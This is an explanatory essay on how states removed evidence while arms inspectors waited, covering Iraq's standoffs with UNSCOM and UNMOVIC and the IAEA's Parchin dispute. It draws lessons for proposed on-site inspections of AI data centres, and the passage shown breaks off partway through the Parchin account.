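# Removing evidence while inspectors wait: Iraq, Parchin and the inspection of AI sites

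## Why the time before an inspection matters

An on-site inspection is a visit by outside officials to a place where a state may be making or keeping something it has agreed to give up. The inspectors compare what they find with what the state has declared. They count equipment, copy documents, question staff, take photographs, install cameras, and collect dust, soil or liquid for laboratories to analyse. Disarmament agreements use such visits because satellite images and written declarations leave many questions unanswered. For example, a weapons plant can look much like a dairy from orbit because only the roof is visible.

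Inspectors can examine only what is still there when they arrive. Once a state learns that they want to see a place, its officials may have hours, months or even years to remove machines, burn papers or dig up the ground before the inspectors get in. Iraq moved equipment and destroyed documents in the 1990s while inspectors waited. Iran demolished buildings and replaced soil at its Parchin military complex from 2012, while it negotiated over a visit.

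Site sanitization means removing, destroying or covering evidence at a place before inspectors examine it. In a statement on three undeclared Iranian locations, the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said that Iran had "sought to sanitize the locations" and that this had impeded the agency's work. The agency had nonetheless found man-made uranium particles at all three.

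### The inspectors

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, United Nations Security Council resolution 687 set the terms of a formal ceasefire with Iraq. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the non-nuclear part and help the IAEA with the nuclear part. According to a United Nations history of the commission, UNSCOM had sent out more than 250 inspection missions by the end of 1998.

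UNSCOM had unusually broad legal powers, and Iraq had no legal right to delay its staff. Under an exchange of letters in May 1991, they could move around Iraq without advance notice, enter any site above or below ground, copy any record, and take samples out of the country for analysis.

The United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 and took over its mandate, with the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix as chairman (United Nations, *UNMOVIC* fact page). Its inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months, from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. They carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. The Security Council ended the commission's mandate in 2007 (United Nations, *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1*, 2007).

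UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, written before the commission closed, records what the two bodies had learned. It is the inspectors' own account and is fairly frank about lost files, bad photographs and vague interview questions. It also warns against borrowing too freely from the Iraqi case, because Iraq accepted its obligations after a military defeat and under continuing military and economic pressure. The commission thought the power to go anywhere at any time was an unlikely model for later inspections.

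The IAEA is a permanent body with a much wider remit. It checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. By its own count, it did this in 190 states in 2024, carrying out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. It handled the nuclear side of the work in Iraq and asked to see Parchin.

### Access delay and removal time

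Much of what inspectors can find depends on two lengths of time. Access delay is the time from an inspectorate's request to enter a place until its inspectors are inside and free to work. It includes any time they spend waiting in a reception room after passing the gate. Removal time is the time needed to remove or destroy a particular piece of evidence so that inspectors can no longer recover it. Each piece of evidence at a site has its own removal time, but there is only one access delay per request.

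Evidence is lost when its removal time is shorter than the access delay and nothing recoverable is left behind. If workers need six hours to take out a machine and the inspectors get in after two, the inspectors will find it, perhaps half dismantled. If they get in after ten, the machine will be gone, but other evidence of it may remain, such as a photograph, an invoice at the supplier's office abroad, or metal dust where it stood.

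The rule describes what a state could do during a delay, which can be much more than it actually does. To use the whole delay, its officials would have to realise what is incriminating, find people and vehicles, and start at once. They may also have nothing to hide and be stalling out of pride or to protect an unrelated military secret.

Delay can still count against a state. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an inspectorate can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a breach. Both measures give a state a reason to let inspectors in, but presuming guilt does not recover removed evidence or establish how many missiles there were or where they went.

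A state that clears a site hurts itself as well as the inspectors, because it may destroy evidence it needs for its own defence. In 1991 Iraq destroyed many of its banned weapons without telling UNSCOM, and it said it had also destroyed much of the paperwork. When it later declared what it had destroyed, it could not prove the quantities. UNMOVIC concluded that no amount of interviews, supplier data, sampling or digging could confirm every part of Iraq's account, and that Iraq faced a longer and more complicated inspection regime as a result.

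### Where the time comes from

A state can gain time at four points, and they differ in who knows about the delay and whether anyone is breaking a rule.

The earliest warning can come from a leak, before inspectors request access. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*, Iraqi agents bugged hotel rooms, conference rooms and offices that inspectors used, and spied on them in Bahrain, where UNSCOM had a field office, and at United Nations headquarters in New York. The foundation is a conservative American think tank arguing a case, but the inspectors' own account makes such leaks easy to believe. Teams in Baghdad shared vehicles, medics, translators and helicopters, so somebody had to coordinate their plans, and UNMOVIC describes how hard it was to do so while keeping the target sites secret. The inspectorates encrypted some messages and sent the most sensitive material by messenger.

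A leak gives the state a head start before inspectors ask to enter. The access delay begins only when they ask, so the head start has to be added to it before the total is compared with the time needed to remove evidence. Inspectors who enter within an hour of asking gain little if the site's manager knew three days earlier that they were coming.

Negotiation over whether to admit inspectors usually takes far more time. The state has not accepted that inspectors may enter the site, so their request opens a discussion about whether they may come, who may come and what they may look at. Loose wording in the mandate encourages such negotiation. Resolution 687 gave inspectors sweeping access to Iraq, but the inspection mandate also referred to respecting Iraq's rights and sovereignty, which UNMOVIC thought gave at least the impression that access had limits. Iraq made use of this when it turned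 inspectors away from what it called presidential sites in the autumn of 1997. According to a United Nations chronology, inspectors completed the first visits to all eight sites in April 1998, after the Secretary-General had travelled to Baghdad to agree on special procedures. Talks over access to Parchin went on for years.

Obstruction at the gate occurs when inspectors have an established right to enter a site but guards keep them outside. In March 1996, according to the same United Nations chronology, Iraq held up UNSCOM teams at five sites for as long as 17 hours. These delays tend to be short because they are open breaches and the diplomatic damage grows with every hour. Inspectors at the gate can also watch the exits, film what leaves and note the time, which they cannot do while access is still being negotiated in another city.

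The last source of delay is the agreement's own dispute procedure. A state objects to a request, a committee hears the objection, there may be a vote, and each step has a time limit. The sum of those limits is the access deadline, the longest access delay that the agreement allows. If a state has seven days to answer a request and a committee then has seven more to rule, the site's managers can plan on two weeks from the first day. Because the agreement allows this delay, nobody can hold it against them. Agreements can also allow much less time. Under the IAEA's right of complementary access, a state must let inspectors in within a day of being asked, and sometimes within two hours. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 183 such visits that year.

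Before a single inspection, a state may hear of the visit early, argue about it for a month, and still keep the inspectors waiting at the gate.

### Objects, records and physical traces

How much harm a delay does depends on what evidence there is to remove. Evidence at an inspected site comes in three kinds. Objects include weapons, machines and stocks of material. Records are written or stored information about the work, such as log books, orders, drawings and computer files. Physical traces are unintended residues of the work, such as particles on a wall or chemicals in the soil.

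Some kinds of evidence take longer to remove than others. Suppose a treaty bans the production of large rocket motors, and a workshop has been making them in secret. It contains a steel mixing machine bolted to the floor, a ring binder with one sheet for every batch of propellant, and propellant residue that has seeped into the concrete. At eight in the morning, inspectors ask to enter. The foreman can burn the binder in ten minutes. Removing the mixer takes until six in the evening, because the workers must unbolt it, find a crane and load a truck. Removing the residue takes three weeks, because they must break up the floor, cart away the rubble and pour new concrete.

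If the inspectors get in at nine, they will be too late to find the binder, but they will still find the mixer and the residue. By the next morning the mixer will be gone too, leaving the residue and empty bolt holes. After a month the residue will also be gone, and the inspectors will only be able to ask why the workshop has a new floor.

Inspectors can learn the least from the evidence that lasts longest. They could have learned from the binder how many motors the workshop made, and when, and from the mixer how many it could make. The residue shows little more than that somebody once handled propellant there. Evidence does not always disappear in this order, since a few vials of a biological agent fit in a coat pocket and a nuclear reactor cannot be taken away in a truck, but the experience in Iraq also suggests that records are easily lost. UNMOVIC found that documents are "easy to destroy,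 hide, withhold, and forge", and doubted that any inspection, however fast and well aimed, could prevent the destruction of paperwork.

It did identify one way around the problem, which was to use records that the inspected state did not control. More than 200 foreign suppliers had sold Iraq major technology, equipment or materials for its chemical, biological and missile programmes, and about 80 branches of foreign banks had handled the payments. Each had its own files, which Iraq could not destroy. Inspectors could not always get these files, but when they could, it mattered less how quickly Iraq could remove its own copies.

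### Why the question arises for AI

Today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on model weights, the numbers that make up an AI model, which its developer stores as files. During training, computers run huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its output. Training requires AI chips, processors that do very many simple calculations at once. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections between them. Baker and colleagues call AI development large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and note that the leading projects were already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

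Some researchers want governments to be able to agree on limits to AI development, but rival governments would be unlikely to accept limits they could not check. Several proposals would therefore send inspectors to data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors counting chips and installing cameras, and argue that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that is years from ready. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the IAEA as a model and proposes starting with trial inspections of only the largest sites. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, go furthest, proposing that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies and read their logs and code. Shih, Song and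 colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a late-November paper written jointly by Chinese and Western researchers, judge that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

Somebody has to unplug the chips at an AI site and carry them out, but much of the other evidence is digital, including the logs of what the chips did and the model weights. The weights are the site's product, the counterpart of the rocket motor, and a company can send them over a network or delete them without any trucks or smoke for inspectors at the gate to film. Files are also easy to copy, so a company that wants to destroy one has to find every copy, including any that an outsider holds. Nobody has yet timed any of this under inspection, because no international agreement that provides for on-site inspection of AI is in force. Estimates of how fast a data centre's evidence could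 disappear therefore have to come from published proposals, technical standards and arithmetic.

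## Iraq: documents and equipment moved while inspectors waited

Iraq is the best-documented case of site sanitization. On several occasions, Iraqi staff cleared out a site while UNSCOM had inspectors at the gate, a helicopter overhead or an aircraft photographing it. The record comes mostly from the inspectors, who were a party to the dispute, and it covers the standoffs in far more detail than ordinary working days. Even for April to October 1997, one of the worse half-years, UNSCOM reported more than 170 site inspections by its visiting teams and more than 700 by its resident teams, most of them without hindrance (United Nations 1997).

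### The first standoffs, 1991 and 1992

Iraq had not declared its calutrons, machines that use very large magnets to separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs from the rest. On 23 June 1991 and again on 25 June, Iraqi officers refused to let a joint IAEA and UNSCOM team into part of a military site at Abu Ghraib, just west of Baghdad. When the inspectors got in on 26 June, the equipment they had come to see was gone.

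The inspectors caught up with the equipment on 28 June at another military site. Guards kept them out there too, and a convoy of loaded trucks drove off while they waited. Iraqi personnel fired into the air to keep the inspectors away from the vehicles, according to the United Nations chronology, but the inspectors photographed the loads. International staff later seized the equipment and supervised its destruction.

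In three days, Iraq had time to load the calutrons onto trucks, but not to destroy them or bury them somewhere safe. Moving them also exposed their magnets, which weighed many tonnes and were easier to see on a road than in a shed.

Richard Butler, then UNSCOM's chairman, described Iraq's reaction to the photographs in *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (1998). Iraq later admitted that it had set up a high-level committee under the senior minister Tariq Aziz two days after the inspectors took the pictures. On 7 July it declared its nuclear programme. UNSCOM understood that the same committee decided to destroy many of Iraq's other banned weapons in secret, before anyone could photograph them too.

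In September an IAEA team entered a building and found a large quantity of papers on Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials took back one set. The inspectors refused to give up a second set, Iraq refused to let them leave with it, and they spent four days in the site's car park. Iraq gave way after the President of the Security Council issued a statement threatening enforcement action.

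The inspectors kept the second set of documents because they were already holding it when the argument started. They had lost the chain of custody for the first set, which is the documented control that shows nobody has swapped or altered a record, so they could not have vouched for any of it even if every page had come back the next morning.

In the longest of the early standoffs, Iraq kept UNSCOM out of the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad from 6 to 29 July 1992. UNSCOM had information it considered reliable that the building held archives on banned weapons. *Iraq*, the Arms Control Association's chronology of the inspections, describes them as documents on missiles. Inspectors watched the ministry from parked cars until 22 July, when they withdrew after attacks on them, leaving the building unwatched for the last week.

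The United States threatened to use force to get the team in, but the Security Council did not. Iraq eventually agreed to an inspection on condition that no American, British or French inspector took part. The team did not find the archive, but the UN chronology describes what it found as "consistent with the removal of items" during the 23-day wait.

### The procedures for sensitive sites

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over crates of hidden weapons papers that it said he had kept on his chicken farm. UNSCOM realised how much it had missed and began investigating who had hidden it. It came to suspect the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, which also protected Saddam Hussein.

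The five delays of up to 17 hours came in March 1996, when UNSCOM tried to enter sites linked to this work. According to the Washington Institute, the standoffs that spring were over Special Republican Guard facilities where UNSCOM suspected Iraq was hiding missiles. The inspectors surrounded the sites and waited. They found no banned items when they got in, but UNSCOM still told the Security Council that its confidence in Iraq had fallen.

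More standoffs followed in June. During them, a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed vehicles moving at premises of the two security forces next to presidential areas, according to UNSCOM's final review of its work, which two ambassadors passed to the Security Council in *Letter Dated 27 January 1999* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999). Pictures taken during other inspections in 1996 and 1997 also showed heavy traffic at Special Republican Guard sites. If UNSCOM read the pictures correctly, an inspection at one site prompted Iraq to clear others, where no inspectors were watching the exits.

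On 22 June 1996 Rolf Ekéus, then UNSCOM's chairman, reached an agreement with Aziz, by then Deputy Prime Minister. Iraq promised immediate access to every site that UNSCOM or the IAEA wished to inspect. In return UNSCOM accepted special procedures, which it called modalities, for sites that Iraq declared sensitive. The inspection team would wait outside such a site for a senior Iraqi official. All movement inside had to stop as soon as the team had arrived and Iraq had declared the site sensitive. Once the official arrived, a small group of inspectors would go in. At one site in 1997, the group had four inspectors.

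Ekéus later defended the bargain to the Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the 2003 war. He said the procedures allowed some delay, but inspectors kept control of the site because they watched the entrances and exits and had a helicopter above. Every member of the Security Council except the United States and Britain welcomed the arrangement. Hans Blix, who led the later inspections, recalled that both the critics and the Iraqis saw it as a limit on rights the Council had already granted. He thought any such concession risked leading to more.

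On paper the trade was reasonable. UNSCOM accepted a short delay, and Iraq promised not to use it to remove or destroy evidence. But the inspectors could enforce only half of that promise. They could watch from the gate and the air for trucks leaving the site, which is called exit monitoring, but they could do very little to stop someone inside from burning documents. To prevent that, they depended on Iraqi staff to carry out the freeze.

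The freeze broke down in September 1997, while a combined chemical and biological team was visiting military sites. On 13 September vehicles moved inside a site after Iraq had declared it sensitive. When an inspector in an UNSCOM helicopter tried to photograph them, an Iraqi officer on board manhandled him. The first four inspectors to enter the site reported signs that somebody had moved or removed documents. Two days later the freeze failed again at another site. The Acronym Institute quoted Butler, who had by then succeeded Ekéus, as saying on 16 September that stopping all movement was one of the "clear conditions" of the arrangement.

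On 17 September the team went to a site in central Baghdad. Iraq declared it sensitive, and the inspectors waited 50 minutes for the senior official. While they waited, they watched and filmed people moving files, burning documents and tipping cans full of ash into a nearby river. The same day, Aziz replied to UNSCOM's complaint about the first two incidents. He called the incidents small and unintended, and wrote that he had given instructions to follow the procedures.

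Iraq took 23 days at the Ministry of Agriculture, but here 50 minutes were enough for it to destroy papers in front of a camera. The film left little doubt that Iraq had broken the agreement, but the papers were lost. UNSCOM admitted to the Security Council that it "cannot know the nature of the hidden and destroyed materials". They may have been missile records, but they may equally have been files on informers or a list of the president's bodyguards.

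The burning was unusual only because there was a camera. At sites it inspected in 1997, UNSCOM regularly found missing files, "cleansed rooms" and "purged computers", according to the review that Türk and van Walsum circulated. Longer delays had the same result. Iraq refused UNSCOM entry to a directorate of its intelligence service in June 1997 and let it in on 29 September. The director answered the inspectors' questions and told them that his organisation did research and analysis and had nothing to do with buying banned equipment. UNSCOM had information to the contrary but got very little from the visit.

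### The presidential sites

Ten days after the burning in Baghdad, Iraq barred inspectors from some places altogether. On 27 and 29 September and 1 October 1997, Iraqi officials stopped inspectors on the road to three sites, saying that they were heading for presidential or residential premises, which were out of bounds. The chief inspector offered to apply the sensitive-site procedures and Butler telephoned Aziz, but neither step got the inspectors in. UNSCOM then called off the inspections itself, because after such a long wait nobody would have trusted any result of a search.

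By January 1998 Iraq was refusing access to eight such sites. On 23 February the United Nations Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, agreed a memorandum in Baghdad that ended the dispute for a while. Iraq again promised immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access. The United Nations promised to respect Iraq's security, sovereignty and dignity, and accepted that a special group under its own commissioner, the diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, would visit the eight sites. Senior diplomats accompanied the inspectors. The arrangement was a larger concession than the one in 1996, because it applied to named places and put a second layer of officials between UNSCOM and the search.

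The memorandum did not itself require anyone to stop moving things inside the sites. It left the working rules to separate procedures, which the United Nations drew up in March. A freeze would have made little difference by then. A survey team had already visited in February to establish the sites' size and boundaries, and the first round of inspections finished on 4 April, more than six months after Iraq had turned the first team back.

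The visits passed without incident. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, reported afterwards that all eight sites had clearly been extensively evacuated. He said the buildings outside Baghdad were mostly empty and inspectors had found no documents or computers in them. Iraq said staff had moved things out because they expected an American air attack. That may well have been true. American forces had been gathering in the region for weeks, the dispute was about the palaces, and a sensible official would have removed the computers whether or not they held anything about weapons.

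In the last confrontation, in July 1998, inspectors at the headquarters of the Iraqi air force found a paper listing the chemical and other "special" weapons that Iraq had used in the war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector at once, and UNSCOM never got it back, although the Security Council demanded its return. In January 2003 Blix told the Council that Iraq had given the paper to UNMOVIC. Until then the inspectors had to rely on figures that team members had noted down before they lost it. These implied that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs against Iran than it had declared, so 6,000 more might have been left over. The notes were much weaker evidence than the original, which UNSCOM could have tested for forgery, but they were enough to cast doubt on its accounts.

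### Iraq's case

The Iraqi government's explanation for the delays was partly sound. Aziz set it out in a letter to the Security Council on 17 March 1996, which the Iraq Inquiry summarises. He wrote that the delays had lasted no longer than practical arrangements required, and that two of the requests had come on a Friday. UNSCOM had promised in 1993 to work in the least intrusive way that still allowed effective monitoring. Aziz called the suggestion that Iraq had used the time to remove equipment and burn papers "not realistic", because more than 50 inspectors with 16 vehicles had surrounded the sites, helicopters had watched from above, and the inspectors had then searched them.

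This is a good argument for anything that needs a truck, but it is much weaker for paper, which people can burn indoors. Aziz was right that the inspectors would notice, but wrong to conclude that nobody would therefore do it. In September 1997, Iraqi staff burned documents even where inspectors could see them.

He also complained about the choice of sites. In June 1997 he wrote that UNSCOM's facilities were serving as "a cover to detect the arrangements made for the security of Iraq" and its leaders, and he singled out the American inspector Scott Ritter. UNSCOM had a legitimate reason to inspect these sites, because it had evidence that the president's guards had hidden weapons. But the guards also knew where the president slept, so anyone who mapped their barracks, vehicles and radio habits to find missile parts would have learned a good deal about how to kill Saddam Hussein. Even UNSCOM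 acknowledged in its final review that the friction was "in some ways understandable".

The suspicion of spying was well founded. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported, drawing on American officials and documents, that American intelligence services had placed agents and listening equipment in UNSCOM's teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. Ekéus said on Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use the inspections for their own ends, including locating Saddam Hussein. In December 1998, hours after the inspectors left, American and British forces began three days of air strikes, whose targets included premises of the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization.

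A guard who kept inspectors waiting could therefore have been protecting a hidden gyroscope, the president's life, or both, and the inspectors could not tell which from the length of the wait. None of this shows that Iraq was honest about its weapons. The spying in Iraq also damaged later inspections, because a government that refuses access can cite it as a reason.

By 1997 Iraq also had less to gain from cooperating. Resolution 687 tied the end of sanctions to disarmament, but that March the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Ekéus told the British inquiry that Aziz had then warned him it would be close to impossible to convince Saddam Hussein that cooperation was worthwhile. Iraq accused UNSCOM of "deliberate prolongation" in a letter now in the UN Archives. The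 sanctions help to explain why the threat of the Security Council's displeasure became less effective, though they do not excuse the burning of files.

### The secret destruction of 1991

In the summer of 1991, after the calutron photographs, Iraq destroyed a large part of its banned arsenal with no inspectors present. This "unilateral destruction", as UNSCOM came to call it, damaged the inspections more than any of Iraq's other removals of evidence. Resolution 687 forbade it, and Iraq admitted it only in March 1992.

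According to figures Butler showed the Security Council, Iraq had declared 48 operational long-range missiles to UNSCOM and kept back 85. It had declared about 38,000 chemical weapons, filled or empty, and kept back about 46,000. It had declared none of its biological weapons. Work crews blew up missiles and warheads and buried the pieces in the desert. They melted other parts in foundries and dropped gyroscopes, which steer a missile, into rivers and canals. Iraq told the Security Council in 1997 that "no written and no visual records were kept", saying it had not foreseen having to prove the destruction.

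To check Iraq's account, UNSCOM inspectors excavated the places that Iraq identified, sorted the fragments and compared them with what Iraq said it had destroyed. This worked best for whole missiles, which are large and leave recognisable wreckage. By October 1997 UNSCOM had accounted for 83 of the 85 missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret, and for 817 of the 819 that Iraq had imported before 1988.

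It worked badly for smaller items. Iraq said that it had destroyed 157 bombs filled with biological agents at a firing range, but UNSCOM could confirm only 25 because unexploded munitions made a full excavation too dangerous. At Al Alam, a dry riverbed near Tikrit, Iraq said that it had destroyed an estimated 100 tonnes of parts and tools for making missile engines. UNSCOM found 12 tonnes. Iraq then said that its staff had returned in the spring of 1992, dug up the assembled components and melted them. Inspectors looked for the metal and could verify 50 of the roughly 200 tonnes that should have come out of the furnaces in several such operations. Iraq then said that some of the material had gone into rivers and canals.

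Iraq planted some of the remains that inspectors dug up, to mislead them. It admitted that in 1992 it had put pieces of ordinary warheads at sites where it claimed to have destroyed "special" warheads, which were made for chemical or biological agents. When pieces of special warheads turned up in 1997 at a spot that Iraq had not declared, Iraqi officials said that a farmer had dug them up elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres down. The next year they dropped this story and admitted that the spot was a separate destruction site.

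UNSCOM's other method was to look at old aerial photographs, which showed what was on the ground on a known date and which Iraq could not alter. At Bismayah, Iraqi officials showed inspectors where they said they had destroyed missile launchers in July 1991. The inspectors marked the spots with crosses large enough to see from the air, so that they could find the same spots in pictures from 1991. The pictures showed no destruction there in July. In August 1997, after six years of coaching witnesses to say July, Iraq changed the date to October.

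Iraq said that ten lorry-loads of missile parts had arrived at Al Alam in July 1991, but the photographs showed more than 100 vehicles. These had left by 18 July, and the photographs showed no sign of destruction until 22 July. UNSCOM already knew that Iraq had diverted some equipment instead of destroying it, because an officer of the Special Republican Guard had hidden a consignment at his villa until March 1992. UNSCOM therefore wanted to know what the other 90 vehicles had carried, which the photographs did not show. Iraq never explained.

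But much of what Iraq said was true. UNSCOM acknowledged that some Iraqi accounts had proved accurate, and American investigators concluded after the war that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq could not prove this, partly because the remains of destroyed weapons establish only a minimum. Fragments of 25 bombs show that at least 25 were destroyed, but not that there were never more. To prove that nothing was left, Iraq had to establish how many weapons it had made, used and destroyed, and it said that the paperwork for much of this no longer existed. The 1998 air force document mattered so much because it contradicted one of the few totals the inspectors had.

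Most of this would have been unnecessary if inspectors had witnessed the destruction in 1991. They could have counted the missiles, noted the serial numbers, watched the explosions and signed a record. Iraq kept the destruction secret because it wanted to hide how advanced its programmes were and to keep some of what it had, and it lied about the details for years after the weapons were gone. Aziz made one fair complaint in a letter of October 1997, which appears in The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. He pointed out that nobody had asked Iraq in 1992 to preserve the remains of its special warheads, and that UNSCOM had seemed to treat the subject as closed in 1995. UNSCOM had initially been too trusting, but an agreement cannot rely on the inspected state to predict which remains will be needed as evidence six years later.

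### The clean-up of 2002 and 2003

After a decade of this, American analysts expected Iraq to clean up before inspections, and they took signs of cleaning as evidence of concealment. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American Secretary of State, told the Security Council that Iraq had cleared close to 30 sites before UNMOVIC's inspectors reached them. He showed two satellite pictures of ammunition bunkers at Taji, north of Baghdad. He said the earlier one showed a guard post for chemical weapons and a decontamination truck. In the later one, from 22 December 2002, both were gone and United Nations vehicles were arriving. He also played recordings of Iraqi officers. In one, an officer told another to remove any mention of nerve agents from radio instructions. In another, an officer referred to an order to clear out scrap areas and abandoned areas.

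Blix described Iraq's access for inspectors this time as prompt, and the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that Iraq had consistently given it "without conditions and without delay", according to a report written that winter and later posted by Sanctions and Security (2020). Inspectors had even been inside the palaces. Powell charged that Iraq had moved evidence before inspectors asked to enter, and rules requiring prompt access cannot shorten the time before a request.

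Blix answered him nine days later and commented on only one of the cases. He said that the bunkers belonged to a declared site which Iraq must have expected the inspectors to visit, and that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart, so any movement of munitions in that time could just as easily have been routine. In 2005, an American presidential commission on the intelligence failures questioned another claim. Analysts had thought that activity at suspected chemical sites was increasing in 2002, but American satellites had also been photographing those sites more often, which may have accounted for the apparent increase.

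After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led body with more than a thousand staff, searched the country for the weapons. It could go where it liked and question officials in custody. In its main report, in September 2004, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible signs that Iraq had made chemical munitions since. It did find a small number of shells and bombs from before 1991. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, but the group lacked evidence that it had destroyed them all. The group believed that Saddam Hussein had wanted to start again once sanctions ended.

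The group's postwar search had gaps. Looters had stripped many sites before the group arrived, and it could not entirely rule out that somebody had taken material to Syria, although it thought an official transfer unlikely. Still, its findings are very hard to reconcile with 30 freshly emptied weapons sites.

The *Iraqi Perspectives Report*, which Kevin Woods and colleagues wrote for the American military in 2006 from captured documents and interviews with Iraqi leaders, gives the best explanation of what the Iraqis were cleaning up. By late 2002 Saddam Hussein had decided to cooperate with the inspectors, and officers were trying to make sure that nothing left over from the old programmes would embarrass them. They had orders to search around their camps for chemical containers and report that there were none. Removing the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions was part of the same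 effort. After years of Iraqi deceit, American analysts took these messages as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

Former officials in American custody had reasons to describe their conduct as innocent, so their testimony alone would prove little. The captured orders are better evidence because Iraqi officers wrote them for each other, not for the Americans. The orders also fit what the Survey Group did and did not find on the ground.

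These orders resemble earlier ones that had a different purpose. Butler described to the Security Council a February 1993 paper from a factory that had made missile launchers. The paper records a decision to leave no official documents about UNSCOM's work on the premises. Staff were to move some to "alternative sites" and destroy others. In April 1991 the managers of Al Atheer, a plant for designing nuclear weapons, had received instructions to remove evidence, hide documents off-site, alter the buildings and hold mock inspections. An analyst who knew about Al Atheer and then heard an officer in 2002 ordering his men to clear out the scrap yard could understandably have suspected that Iraq was hiding evidence.

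The mistake was to ask whether a guilty state would clean up without also asking how often an innocent one would, which matters just as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state with hidden weapons cleans its sites before nine inspections in ten, and that a frightened state with none does so before six in ten. An analyst who first thought the two equally likely should, on seeing a clean-up, raise the probability of hidden weapons from 50 to 60 per cent, because nine of every fifteen clean-ups would be by states with hidden weapons. That increase is a reason to send inspectors back with sampling kits, but a very poor reason to invade. If the innocent state cleaned up before only one inspection in ten, the same observation would raise the probability to 90 per cent.

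By 2002 Iraq had good reason to be in the first of these positions. It faced the threat of invasion, its officers did not know exactly what their predecessors had left behind, and one forgotten shell could have counted as a breach. In June 1991, by contrast, inspectors had photographs of the calutrons on the trucks leaving Iraqi bases, so they did not need to infer anything from the trucks' departure.

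## Parchin, 2012 to 2014: demolition and resurfacing during the talks

Inspectors kept waiting at a gate in Iraq could usually see some of what happened behind it, but the IAEA had nobody at the gate at Parchin. From early 2012 the agency negotiated with Iran in Vienna and Tehran over a visit to one building. During the talks it collected satellite photographs of demolition, scraping and resurfacing around the building. The agency first entered the building in September 2015, three years and seven months after it had asked.

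Parchin is a military explosives factory south-east of Tehran, with hundreds of buildings spread over about 40 square kilometres of desert and mountain. Those figures come from *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, which Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in January 2013. Kelley thought the IAEA had probably misread both the building and the work around it, and his objections are the most detailed anyone published.

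### The suspected chamber

In an implosion bomb, conventional explosives surround a core of highly enriched uranium or plutonium and squeeze it until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. The squeeze has to be very even. To test a design without setting off a nuclear explosion, engineers replace the core with a dummy of another heavy material, detonate the explosives, and use flash X-rays and other very fast instruments to record how the dummy deforms. These tests are called hydrodynamic experiments because metal under such pressure flows like a liquid.

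In November 2011 the IAEA (2011) reported that, according to several member states, Iran had built a large steel vessel for hydrodynamic experiments and installed it at Parchin in 2000. The IAEA called such experiments "strong indicators of possible weapon development". The vessel was a cylinder designed to contain the explosion of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. Western intelligence agencies put its size at roughly 18.8 by 4.6 metres, according to the research group Open Briefing.

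The agency also noted that a closed chamber, a dummy core without nuclear material, or both, could have kept the site free of nuclear contamination. An effective chamber would have let little uranium reach the soil outside. The tests themselves would have left no uranium at all if the dummy cores were made of tungsten, as some of the agency's information suggested.

Satellite pictures fitted this account and appeared to show that Iran had put a large cylinder in place, built a structure around it, and later raised an earth bank between that building and its neighbour. The agency also matched the cylinder's dimensions to a publication by a foreign expert who had spent most of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme before working in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. The press named him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet scientist who specialised in making tiny diamonds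 with explosives. Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011) reports that Danilenko firmly denied helping to build a chamber. Iran said he had come to work on diamonds.

Kelley doubted that the chamber existed, and wrote that if it did, it was "a white elephant". He pointed out that weapons designers have normally done these tests outdoors, or in a tunnel if the explosion is large, as Pakistan did in the 1980s. Parchin had a large tunnel complex about five kilometres from the building, and the IAEA had shown no public interest in it. He thought the alleged chamber was too large for testing neutron initiators, the small devices that start the chain reaction, and too small for a full-scale bomb. It would have weighed more than 300 tonnes, and he did not see how Iran could have made it in the few months available. An odd concrete collar around part of it would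 have obstructed the instruments. In a later critique, SIPRI (2015) put the weight of this concrete at about 700 tonnes.

These are good reasons to think a competent weapons programme would not have wanted the chamber, but weaker reasons to think Iran did not build it, since governments do buy expensive things that turn out to be of little use. The IAEA (2015) later acquired more satellite images, which supported its view that a large cylindrical object had stood at the location in the summer of 2000. It had much less evidence of what Iran did with the object, and believed Iran had stopped using the building in late 2003.

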